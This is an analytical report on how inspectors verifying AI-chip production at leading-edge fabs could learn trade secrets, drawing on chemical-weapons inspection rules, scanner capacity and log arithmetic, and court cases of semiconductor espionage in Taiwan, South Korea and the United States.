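The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to carry out inspections. The treaty's annex on confidential information has the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*.

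The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organization to collect the minimum information it needs and show it only to staff who need to know. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The annex also calls for a system for classifying information and storing it securely, and it lets a plant keep photographs and plans locked up on its own premises, much as the second US trial did.

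Managed access under the treaty involves some bargaining. During a challenge inspection, a host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers, but if it closes off an area, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. It can also ask them to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If they picked five buildings out of 20, they would have a one-in-four chance of finding a hidden production line on that visit, and 15 buildings would stay closed. In a fab, inspectors could choose bays or rooms instead, provided the host could not move the evidence after they had chosen.

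A country can reject any inspector on the OPCW's list, but an objection to one it has already accepted takes effect only after 30 days. A counterintelligence service that learned the day before an inspection that an inspector was a spy could not use an objection to keep him out, although it could assign him more escorts.

If a member country alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity. A special commission hears disputes involving both a member country and the organization. But the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff and offers companies no compensation. As at the IAEA, waiving immunity also helps only if some government is willing to prosecute.

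### What Congress added

Congress dealt with several of these gaps in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. It bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from doing so, which suggests that companies were nervous about their own regulators too. A Commerce Department official leads the government's host team under 15 C.F.R. Part 710.

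When deciding whether to object to an inspector, the president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has taken part in terrorism, has committed a serious crime, or would endanger the country's national security or "economic well-being." The reference to economic well-being covers industrial espionage even when no military secret is at stake. Courts cannot review the president's decision.

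The act exempts companies' confidential business information from Freedom of Information Act requests, with some exceptions, and punishes officials who willfully disclose it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advises companies to identify this information before inspectors arrive. Companies can also sue the US government for damage an international inspector causes, so they don't have to pursue the inspector abroad. They would still have to prove the theft, and the first sign is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product for less.

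Two other provisions protect secrets but weaken verification. No sample taken in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory, and the president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Arms control specialists objected that other countries could copy these exemptions. China would surely ask for the same exemptions in a fab agreement, and if each president could refuse any inspection, neither country could be sure its inspectors would get in.

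### The record since 1997

The OPCW has inspected industrial plants thousands of times, and no inspector is publicly known to have passed a company's secrets to a competitor. As with the nuclear inspectorates, a successful theft might never have come to light. The organization generally limits its staff to seven years' service, so most inspectors eventually need another job. The Office of Technology Assessment had recommended permanent careers partly because they would reduce the temptation to spy.

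The OPCW's procedure for handling confidentiality breaches has had one prominent test, which did not involve trade secrets. In 2019, internal documents leaked from its inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Director-General ordered an investigation, which concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Both had already left the OPCW, so it could not dismiss them.

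Russia, a member of the OPCW, has also tried to get at the organization's information without using an inspector. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them beside OPCW headquarters with equipment for breaking into wireless networks. They were probably not after chemical companies' secrets, since the OPCW was then working on a poisoning in Britain that the British government blamed on Russia.

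### The biological protocol

American drug makers, by contrast, lobbied hard against routine visits by inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The United States ended the negotiations in July 2001 by rejecting the draft, which it said would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

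The Bush administration had other reasons besides trade secrets. It thought the protocol would not catch cheats, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in ordinary equipment and then sterilize the equipment. It also wanted to protect American research on biological defense, and it feared that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to weaken export controls. Military secrecy had been a problem in the chemical talks too, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered it a much greater one than companies' worries about proprietary data.

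Trial visits only partly supported the drug makers' fears. Britain practiced inspections at its own pharmaceutical and vaccine plants in the 1990s and reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets, though the inspectors were friendly, as in the chemical trials. The companies were still right to worry about samples, because a few stolen cells of a production strain can be enough to grow more of it. The draft protocol addressed much of their concern by letting the host decide how much visitors saw on routine visits. That also made the visits less likely to uncover a violation, which was Washington's other complaint.

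Chemical companies may have been easier to persuade because they had helped write the rules. Their main US association began supporting a ban in 1978, and in 1991 it joined foreign counterparts in asking for inspections to cover many more plants, so that each was less likely to be visited. Governments adopted part of the idea. Spreading inspections across more plants would do little for chipmakers, because there are so few leading-edge fabs that inspectors would probably visit all of them.

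## What an inspector could learn inside a leading-edge fab

Visitors to TSMC's Arizona fab cannot bring in electronic devices or even paper, according to a BBC report that 9to5Mac summarized. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could carry notebooks. An agreement with China would require TSMC to admit engineers who would pose a far greater risk than a journalist. How much they learned would depend largely on what they were there to check.

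Fabs also keep secrets from the companies they depend on. Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing* quotes Aftkhar Aslam as saying that fabs give even the most powerful equipment suppliers little or no information, especially the makers of deposition and etching machines. Aslam heads a data company that sells software for sharing such information, so he has some interest in describing fabs as cautious, but industry guidelines also suggest that they are. CIOL's *ISMI intros guidelines to protect semicon IP* lists recipes, run rates (how fast a machine processes wafers) and diagnostic data among the things chipmakers want to protect. *Securing Fab Data* (2026), from the industry trade association SEMI, adds yield models and records of engineering changes.

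A fab's appearance is less of a secret. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra-rare video look inside its fabs* describes a video TSMC published of a flight over its working cleanroom in Arizona, with hundreds of machines in view. TSMC presumably checked every shot, but most of what it hides is numbers and sequences, such as how fast a machine runs and which step follows which, and inspectors would come to collect numbers.

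### Five checks, from the gate inward

Proposals for AI agreements include little detail about what inspectors would do in a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found that six would track chip production but only three include fab inspections. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would have inspectors determine how many chips a fab makes and verify that the chips follow any agreed rules on hardware. Inspectors can count chips from further away than they can check a design. The table lists five possible checks, starting with the least intrusive.

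| Check | What it can establish | What else it exposes | What remains if the host hides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring shipments at the gate | How many wafers enter and leave | Suppliers, materials, customers | A count of sealed boxes with coded labels |
| Counting scanners | The most the fab could make | Machine models, part of the layout | A count by model along a fixed route |
| Reading scanner logs | How much the scanners worked | Speed, light dose, number of patterned layers | A monthly total of exposures |
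| Tracing wafers through the line | Whether undeclared batches are in production | Order of steps, bottlenecks, repairs | Spot checks on coded carriers |
| Sampling finished chips | Whether the product is a permitted one | Design, materials, dimensions, perhaps yield | A pass-or-fail test of performance |

### At the gate

A 300-millimeter wafer weighs about 128 grams, and fabs usually ship wafers in boxes of 25. A fab making 86,400 wafers a month would ship about 115 full boxes a day, which a small team could count and weigh without opening. Blank wafers going in should equal finished wafers coming out plus scrap and wafers still in production, the same kind of balance that inspectors draw up for uranium.

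Wafers still in production are the weak point in an inspector's count. If each wafer spends three months in the fab, about 259,000 are inside at any time, and production cannot stop while someone counts them. A 1 percent error would hide about 2,600 wafers, enough for almost 100,000 AI chips at 38 working chips per wafer, the figure for a 60 percent yield.

Wafers are also easy to carry. The 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart would fit on 132 wafers weighing 17 kilograms, about as much as a packed suitcase. The monitors at Magna could ignore any load shorter than 3.68 meters, but monitors at a fab would have to search employees' cars.

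A competitor could learn from delivery labels whose photoresist the fab uses, and could use the quantities to estimate how many layers need it. The host could repack these materials, or bring them in through another entrance if inspectors could make sure no wafers left that way. Addresses on outgoing boxes identify customers and packaging plants, but the host can replace them with codes.

Counting wafers at the fab's gate does not show what is on them. Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, and that the processes used for AI chips also make smartphone chips. They still think AI chips are easy to recognize, partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. But that memory is joined to the processor at the packaging plant, after the wafer has left the fab. Inspectors might therefore learn more from monitoring packaging plants and memory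 suppliers than from monitoring the fab's gate, while staying away from the process recipe. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three companies that produce this memory. A cheat could still send wafers to a secret packaging plant, but would also need a secret supply of memory.

An inspector could also work out a fab's secret yield by combining two counts that are harmless separately. At 64 chips per wafer, 86,400 wafers carry about 5.5 million chips. If the packaging plant receives 3.3 million working ones, the yield is 60 percent. Scher and colleagues would treat defective chips as functional until officials had certified their destruction. This is a sensible precaution against working chips being falsely reported as scrap, but counting the scrap also reveals the yield. The inspectorate could have separate teams count wafers and chips and let neither see the other's total, but somebody would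 still have to compare the totals, or both governments would have to trust a computer to do it.

### Counting scanners

Twenty EUV scanners that each expose 150 wafers an hour and run for 80 percent of a 720-hour month make 1,728,000 exposures. If every wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the scanners can process at most 86,400 wafers a month. These inputs are round figures, but published figures are available for each.

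*Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024), by ASML's finance chief, puts the average for advanced logic chips at 19 to 21 EUV exposures per wafer in 2025 and 25 to 30 in 2030. One recent ASML scanner processes 160 wafers an hour and its successor more than 220, according to van Gerven, an editor at the trade magazine Bits&Chips. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reports that an upgrade raises the newer model to 230. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported average scanner availability of about 75 percent in 2019. ASML's target for its newest type of scanner is 90 percent at the end of 2026, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

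| Twenty scanners | Wafers an hour | Share of time running | EUV exposures per wafer | Most wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 150 | 80% | 20 | 86,400 |
| Older model, 2019 availability | 160 | 75% | 20 | 86,400 |
| Newer model | 220 | 80% | 20 | 126,720 |
| Upgraded model, high availability | 230 | 90% | 20 | 149,040 |
| The same, with a process of about 2030 | 230 | 90% | 30 | 99,360 |

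A fab with 20 upgraded scanners could declare 86,400 wafers a month and still have capacity for another 62,640, enough for about 2.4 million AI chips. Inspectors would need to know each scanner's model and whether ASML had upgraded it, which they might not be able to see from outside. Even then, counting scanners would give them only the fab's maximum output, and the worry is about fabs that claim to make less than their machines allow.

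Counting a fab's scanners would tell an inspector fairly little that is secret, because much of the information is public. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (Van Gerven, 2025) lists the owners of the first machines of ASML's newest type. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* puts TSMC's EUV fleet at 130 scanners in mid-2024 and perhaps 200 now. TSMC does seem to want to keep exact figures private. When it presented its progress, it gave only ratios: ten times as many scanners in 2023 as in 2019, and 30 times as many EUV wafers (AnandTech, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*).

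The number of tools in each fab is more sensitive than the process it runs, which TSMC has already disclosed for most of its fabs. Estimates of TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity for the end of 2026 range from about 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, according to Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*. An exact tool count would narrow that range, and a competitor could use it to judge whether TSMC was short of capacity and how hard to bargain with its customers.

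Much of this check could take place outside the fab. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of critical chipmaking equipment, and ASML knows where it has delivered every scanner. An inspector would then only have to confirm that the machines were where the register placed them. But a register based on ASML's sales would miss any scanner that China built itself, so American inspectors would have more reason to search a Chinese fab than Chinese inspectors would have to search an American one. If an agreement had closed a fab altogether, nobody would need to go inside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests confirming a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use.

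### Reading the logs

Inspectors could read a scanner's logs to find out whether it was idle or busy. Lithography machines can record every movement inside them, according to *Lithography tool improvement at productivity and performance with data analysis*, so the logs would be good evidence of how much a fab had made. They would also contain much of the process recipe.

An inspector could estimate a scanner's light dose from the speed shown in its log. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* specifies at least 170 wafers an hour for that scanner at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimeter, and at least 135 at 30. Those rates work out to about 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. If the log shows 150 wafers an hour, or 24 seconds each, the dose is probably about 25. The real calculation is messier because scanners age and chip layouts differ, but a competitor with the same model could calibrate the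 estimate on its own machine. The dose is one of the settings a fab adjusts to balance speed against defects, and it gives an expert some idea of how sensitive the photoresist is.

The number of exposures per wafer is a bigger problem. Suppose the logs show 1,728,000 exposures in a month and the fab declares 60,000 wafers. That is 28.8 exposures per wafer, which is within the range Dassen expects for 2030, so the fab may be running a more complex process. But it may also be exposing each wafer 20 times and hiding 26,400 wafers, enough for about a million AI chips. To tell which, inspectors need to know how many EUV exposures the process uses per wafer, and that number is part of the process design. They could use it to tell apart even closely related processes. TSMC's N3E uses fewer double exposures than the original N3, and Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* infers from the company's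 public statements that it is also cheaper.

The host could disclose only the monthly total of exposures and give the number per wafer as a range. With a range of 19 to 21, 1,728,000 exposures would correspond to between about 82,300 and 90,900 wafers. This would hide the exact design but leave about 8,700 wafers a month unexplained, enough for 330,000 AI chips. A narrower range would let inspectors detect smaller violations but reveal more about the process. Test wafers and repeated exposures would make the estimate less precise, and the figures from a fab that makes several products would show only an average.

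Chipmakers already have some experience with splitting data this way. SEMI describes a standard under which equipment suppliers and their customers agree on which machine data they may share. Semiconductor Engineering describes "use but can't see" arrangements, in which software analyzes a company's data without showing it to the other side. Inspectors could use such software to get a yes or no on whether the logs fit the declaration. This would protect the recipe better than a redacted log, but inspectors would have to trust that the host had fed in the real logs, and the host would have to trust that the software revealed nothing else. The host would have reason for caution, because *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) reconstructed sensitive images of chips from a system that had let several parties train a model together without sharing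 their raw data.

A sealed counter on each scanner would be simpler, but one of the parties would have to build it. ASML knows the machines best, but Beijing would probably not trust a Dutch company that already follows Western export controls. The host would also doubt any device attached to its most valuable equipment, for the same reasons Iraq had to distrust UNSCOM's cameras.

### Following wafers through the line

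Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) reports, based on TSMC's video, that about 700 closed pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks in the Arizona fab. The factory's software directs each pod to its next step. An inspector with access to that software could look for pods that did not belong to any declared product. A cheat would have to keep a second set of records to fool the inspector.

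The same access would show an inspector the order of more than a thousand steps, the type of machine used for each, and how long wafers wait between steps. He would also see which steps the fab repeats, and so where its engineers are having trouble. A record of all this would contain most of the process recipe, but not the machine settings.

Spot checks would reveal much less. The host could give every pod a code and deposit a sealed list of the codes before the inspection. Inspectors would stop pods at random and check whether their codes were on the list. If 5 percent of the pods were undeclared, checking 60 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would not learn where any pod had come from or was going.

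This works only if inspectors can sample from all the pods, including those in storage. They might want to halt the transport system first so that the host could not move anything out of reach. But some steps must follow one another within hours or the wafers spoil, so the host would have a legitimate reason to refuse a long halt. A correct code also proves only that the host declared the pod, and the host could have listed forbidden AI chips as phone processors.

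### Testing what comes out

Inspectors have to examine the chip to catch a false label. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished one apart. A laboratory strips off the layers one at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope, which is slow and expensive, according to *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026).

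Dismantling a sample of a chip already on sale reveals little that is new, because competitors can buy one and do the same. It may therefore reveal less than reading a scanner's log. Dismantling chips for weapons, or designs that a customer has not yet released, could reveal more. Inspectors should take their samples from packaged chips that have passed their tests, because whole wafers would let them count the faulty chips and learn the yield.

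The host might allow only an electrical test, done on its own premises, to show whether a chip is faster than the permitted limit. This resembles the go/no-go test at enrichment plants, where uranium cannot be made to appear less enriched than it is. A chip designer, however, could switch off part of a processor with a lock that software could remove after the inspection. To rule that out, inspectors would need to compare the sample with its full design, which usually belongs to a customer such as Nvidia rather than to the fab.

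The main difference from inspecting a nuclear plant is that a fab inspector needs to see the pattern printed on a wafer to tell AI chips from phone processors, so covering the pattern to protect it also hides the evidence. At a nuclear plant, inspectors can determine whether uranium is permitted by weighing and measuring it.

Governments could make chips more like uranium by limiting the total number of leading-edge wafers, whatever was printed on them. Inspectors would then only need to count wafers. But the limit would also restrict phones and laptops, and a phone company that wanted an exemption would have to show inspectors its designs. Counting would also reveal a fab's output, which is commercially sensitive. Urenco, by contrast, publishes the capacity of its enrichment plants and hides the machines. Inspectors would be there to verify the fab's output, so the host could only decide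 how precisely to reveal it.

### Who could use a glimpse

A rival that learns a secret may still be unable to use it. Chipmakers have trouble copying even their own processes. Small differences hurt yields when Intel moved a process between its own sites, so it developed "Copy Exactly!", a method in which a new fab reproduces the original's machines and settings as closely as possible. TSMC sent hundreds of engineers from Taiwan to help start production in Arizona, even though the staff there had the company's documents. Outside the industry, the sociologist Harry Collins found in the 1970s that laboratories could not build a new type of laser from written accounts alone and needed contact with someone who had already built one.

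TSMC's use of its EUV scanners is another example of tacit knowledge. AnandTech reports that the company doubled the number of wafers each scanner processed per day between 2019 and 2023, apparently through its own innovations. Better machines explain some of the gain. Slides by ASML (2022) give 112 and 135 wafers an hour for the two older models and 160 for the next, an improvement of 19 to 43 percent. ASML may also have helped reduce breakdowns. But a good part of the doubling seems to come from how TSMC runs and maintains the machines, which a competitor could not learn by buying a scanner or looking at one. TSMC also makes its own pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a photomask, and a visitor could not learn how to make one just by seeing it.

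An inspector probably could not copy a leading-edge process just by looking, but may see the one piece his employer is missing. Suppose the employer's engineers have eight possible remedies for a defect, only one of which works, and each takes two months to try. Trying them in random order would take 4.5 trials on average, or nine months. If a glimpse of the host's equipment rules out four of the remedies, the average falls to 2.5 trials, or five months. A novice would save no time, because he could not run the trials or recognize what the glimpse meant.

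The Monsanto engineer at Luling, who knew chemistry but not the plant's process, fits this pattern. A brief look inside a plant is most useful to people who are close behind technically and stuck on the same problem.

By that measure, the companies with the most to gain from TSMC's EUV settings are Intel and Samsung. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it could make better use of hints about etching, deposition or polishing, where its DUV process faces versions of the same problems. The dose figures and exposure counts in TSMC's logs would become much more valuable to China if it developed an EUV scanner that worked in production. TSMC might also worry about the Americans escorting the inspectors, since some of them could have worked for Intel or could join it later.

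An inspector could also learn more by staying longer, because tacit knowledge passes between people who work together and talk about what went wrong. A two-day tour along a fixed route would transfer very little of it. An inspector stationed in the cleanroom for a year, talking with the same engineers, could absorb a lot more. Rotating inspectors frequently would limit this, but new inspectors would be worse at noticing changes.

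### Devices, networks and staff

In August 2018 a computer virus spread through several TSMC fabs and stopped production after staff connected a new machine without first scanning it. The accident showed how much harm one connection could do. TSMC's *Information Security* now lists scanning as a way to keep infected machines out of its fabs. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (Lapedus, 2020) reported that old equipment had left fabs vulnerable and that Intel and others were drafting new standards in response.

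An obvious rule would bar inspectors from plugging anything into the fab's machines. If they need a machine's data, the host can export it through a one-way link. Neither side would trust the other to supply cameras and counters, so the inspectorate could bring two identical units of each device. The host would pick one at random to take apart, and inspectors would install the other. If the host's engineers were good enough to find any tampering, a government that had altered one unit would have an even chance of exposure each time, and altering both would guarantee it.

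None of this would stop theft over the internet. The Wire China describes hackers who stayed inside a semiconductor supplier's network for more than a year. Hackers with that access can copy whole files, while an inspector has a few hours and can take away only what he remembers. A visit is more useful for reaching machines that the fab has cut off from outside networks, or for learning which supplier's connection to attack. SEMI describes supplier access as one of the highest-risk points in a fab, because suppliers often have more privileges than they need and fab staff can see little of what they do with them. A few closely watched inspectors would probably add less to this risk than the service engineers who come in every week.

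Recruitment is harder to prevent, partly because talking to staff is a good way to find violations. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective in checking claims, including those about chip production. An engineer who knows about a hidden product line is unlikely to mention it with a security officer in the room. But if the officer leaves, the inspector can offer the engineer money or bring up a relative who lives in the inspector's country.

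The two governments could have a neutral interviewer see employees in private, with names drawn at random so that an intelligence service could not choose its target. This would make recruitment attempts less likely, but the inspectorate would need interviewers whom both sides trusted. The host could also replace names on badges with numbers and use escorts who know nothing about the process. These escorts would have little information to sell, but they would be bad at noticing when the answer to an innocent-sounding question could save a competitor six months of work.

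An intelligence service can already find engineers at conferences, through recruiters and on professional networking sites. An inspector could see which of them matter inside the fab, such as whom the others call when a machine stops. Someone else from the service, who had never been near the fab, could then try to recruit those engineers months later.

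## How chipmaking secrets have leaked: court and company records

A rival state can obtain a chipmaker's secrets without an inspection. Competitors have done so for decades, mostly through people who worked for the chipmaker or one of its suppliers. Inspectors matter only to the extent that they add to these losses. Court cases in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States show how such thefts usually work.

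### Photographs in a meeting room

The case that most resembles theft by a visitor began in August 2023 at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Chen Li-ming, who had worked on yield at a TSMC fab, had moved to the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, a subsidiary of Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. He met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a visitors' meeting room. According to the court's summary, as reported by the news site Domino Theory, Wu opened a file on TSMC's 2-nanometer process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph the screen with his phone. In May 2025 Chen did much the same at the home of another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who opened the file over a remote connection.

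A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so he used an unsuspecting colleague's login from May 2024 to June 2025 and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of what he found, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Some of the pictures concerned the generation after 2-nanometer.

Prosecutors said Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy more of them, rather than to help a rival fab, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). In April 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and his co-defendants Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, about US$4.7 million, but will suspend the fine if the company pays the same amount to TSMC and the treasury.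 The Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached anyone else.

Chen Li-ming never had to enter a cleanroom, so a ban on phones inside the fab would not have stopped him. Inspectors would spend much of their time in meeting rooms, going through records with the fab's staff, so the same search for electronics would have to apply there. The case is also a reason not to staff inspections with experts from equipment makers, because those companies can profit from knowing what a chipmaker needs even if they have no fab of their own.

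TSMC detected the leak itself, through an internal investigation, but only about two years after the first photographs.

### Samsung's recipe, copied by hand

The largest group of recent cases involves Samsung and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. When CXMT was founded in 2016, Samsung was already making DRAM with an 18-nanometer process. Korean prosecutors say a Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT copied hundreds of steps of that process by hand, including equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to raise yield. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* reports their claim that CXMT then used the notes to reconstruct the process.

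The researcher allegedly took notes by hand because Samsung's security could have caught a download or a camera. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* describes about 600 steps on 12 pages, written over several days, while IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China* describes hundreds of pages. If the lower figure is right, the recipe would fit in the notebook that INF inspectors could carry. Diep's (2025) *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* values that recipe at over a billion dollars. But the researcher had the document in front of him for days, and no escort should allow an inspector that much access.

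Prosecutors also say CXMT planned the theft. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes an alleged schedule called Project Hefei, after CXMT's home city. Under the schedule, CXMT would get Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development by July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that a former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon, who joined CXMT after 28 years at Samsung, testified that CXMT wanted the recipe from the start.

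Jeon's trial produced some rare evidence on how much of a recipe people can remember. CXMT's first plan for the process had 536 steps. Prosecutors said at the appeal that the plan grew to 615 steps after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation. They took the increase as a sign that Samsung technology had leaked, and Jeon answered that he had only suspected this. At his first trial he had argued that former Samsung engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, ZDNet Korea).

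Jeon may have had a motive for each answer. If memory was enough, nobody had needed to steal a document, and by the time of the appeal he could hope for a lighter sentence by cooperating. The step counts are better evidence. If the first plan came from memory, people who had worked for Samsung for years left out 79 steps, or 13 percent of the final number, though some of those may have been the specialist's own additions. An inspector would do far worse. Even if he memorized ten steps perfectly on each visit, he would need 60 visits to collect 600. At four visits a year, that would take 15 years, and the process would be obsolete by then.

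The Seoul High Court cut Jeon's sentence from seven years to five in October 2026. It found that he had compiled information on equipment purchases but had not worked directly on development, and it credited him for testifying in related cases. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison* puts his alleged earnings from CXMT at 2.9 billion won, about $2 million, over six years. He admitted that CXMT's Korean staff were told to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Anyone arrested or stopped at the border was to send four hearts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app.

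In April the same court sentenced a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim to six years and four months for leaking the 18-nanometer process to CXMT. It also sentenced a former executive and an employee of a partner company, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. These convictions are of individuals, and the claim that CXMT planned the whole thing is still an allegation by prosecutors.

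It is hard to say how much the leaks helped CXMT. Prosecutors estimate that the leaks cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in revenue in 2024 alone, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. But CXMT also had technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, reports that Polaris Innovations, which had bought Qimonda's patents, licensed many of them to CXMT in 2019. CXMT's leaders also once claimed to have 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's documents. Those documents could have taught CXMT a good deal about making memory, but Qimonda closed years before anyone made 18-nanometer DRAM.

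### Files, lawsuits and job applications

TSMC sued SMIC in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets with them. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC soon sued again, and after a California jury found in its favor in 2009, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares. SMIC still kept its engineers and is now China's leading chipmaker.

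The U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* announced an indictment over the alleged theft of DRAM secrets from Micron, an American memory company. Prosecutors alleged that employees leaving Micron's Taiwanese business took the secrets to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. One engineer allegedly downloaded more than 900 files before he left.

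UMC pleaded guilty to a trade secret charge in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua, the state-owned company accused of receiving the secrets, went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in 2024, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. So the United States could show that a theft had happened but not that Jinhua was guilty of it. A case against a government accused of using an inspector as a spy would be even harder to prove, because that government could refuse to let investigators question the inspector.

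ASML has lost information at least twice. In early 2023 it disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, though it did not think the loss was material to its business. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing information to a contact in Russia. The engineer had worked for ASML and the chipmaker NXP.

Some employees seem to steal secrets on their own initiative, to help them get another job. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted a former senior engineer at the memory maker Nanya for secretly filming confidential information, allegedly to win a well-paid post in China (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026)). In South Korea, an appeal court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies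 while looking for work. One of the companies was Huawei's chip unit, according to Wang (2026) in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*. An inspector a few years from retirement might also steal secrets to get a job, even if his government never asked him to.

The alleged beneficiaries also include an American company, Intel. Domino Theory reports that Taiwanese prosecutors are investigating Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC executive whom TSMC accuses of leaking secrets to Intel, his next employer. Intel has said it has no reason to believe the allegations have merit.

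### Spying by governments

Most of these cases involve companies and ambitious engineers, but prosecutors in Taiwan trace one to the Chinese military. In July 2026 they indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, and asked for a seven-year sentence. They say an office under China's Central Military Commission ordered Ding Xiaohu, a Hong Kong man, to recruit agents in Taiwan, and that he visited repeatedly and reached the manager through an intermediary.

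The two men allegedly planned a company in China to analyze chipmaking materials, and the manager drafted a scheme to staff it with Taiwanese engineers. To impress investors, he allegedly copied 21 TSMC documents and took them home. TSMC noticed and recovered them all before any technology leaked, according to *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026). Ding has died, so no court will test the claim about who sent him.

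If the account is right, Ding used short visits to find people and never had to see a fab. Inspectors would make similar trips with better cover, and they would meet the fab's engineers through their work, whereas Ding apparently needed an intermediary to reach an engineer.

Hackers can steal chipmaking secrets without an insider. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, reported in 2020 that a group it linked to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies, looking for chip designs and source code. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the same group had been inside NXP's network for more than two years. China's government generally denies such accusations.

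In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that there is now less optimism about Chinese restraint. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, described hacking as one of several methods. China also buys data from commercial vendors, collects it from telecommunications networks and recruits foreign experts.

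Lohn pointed out that stolen designs for an EUV machine would not be enough to build one or keep it running, because both depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But he expects this protection to weaken as companies reorganize their work around AI agents and write more of that knowledge down, where hackers can copy it. Hackers could then steal more from such a chipmaker's network, while an inspector on a fixed route would see no more than before.

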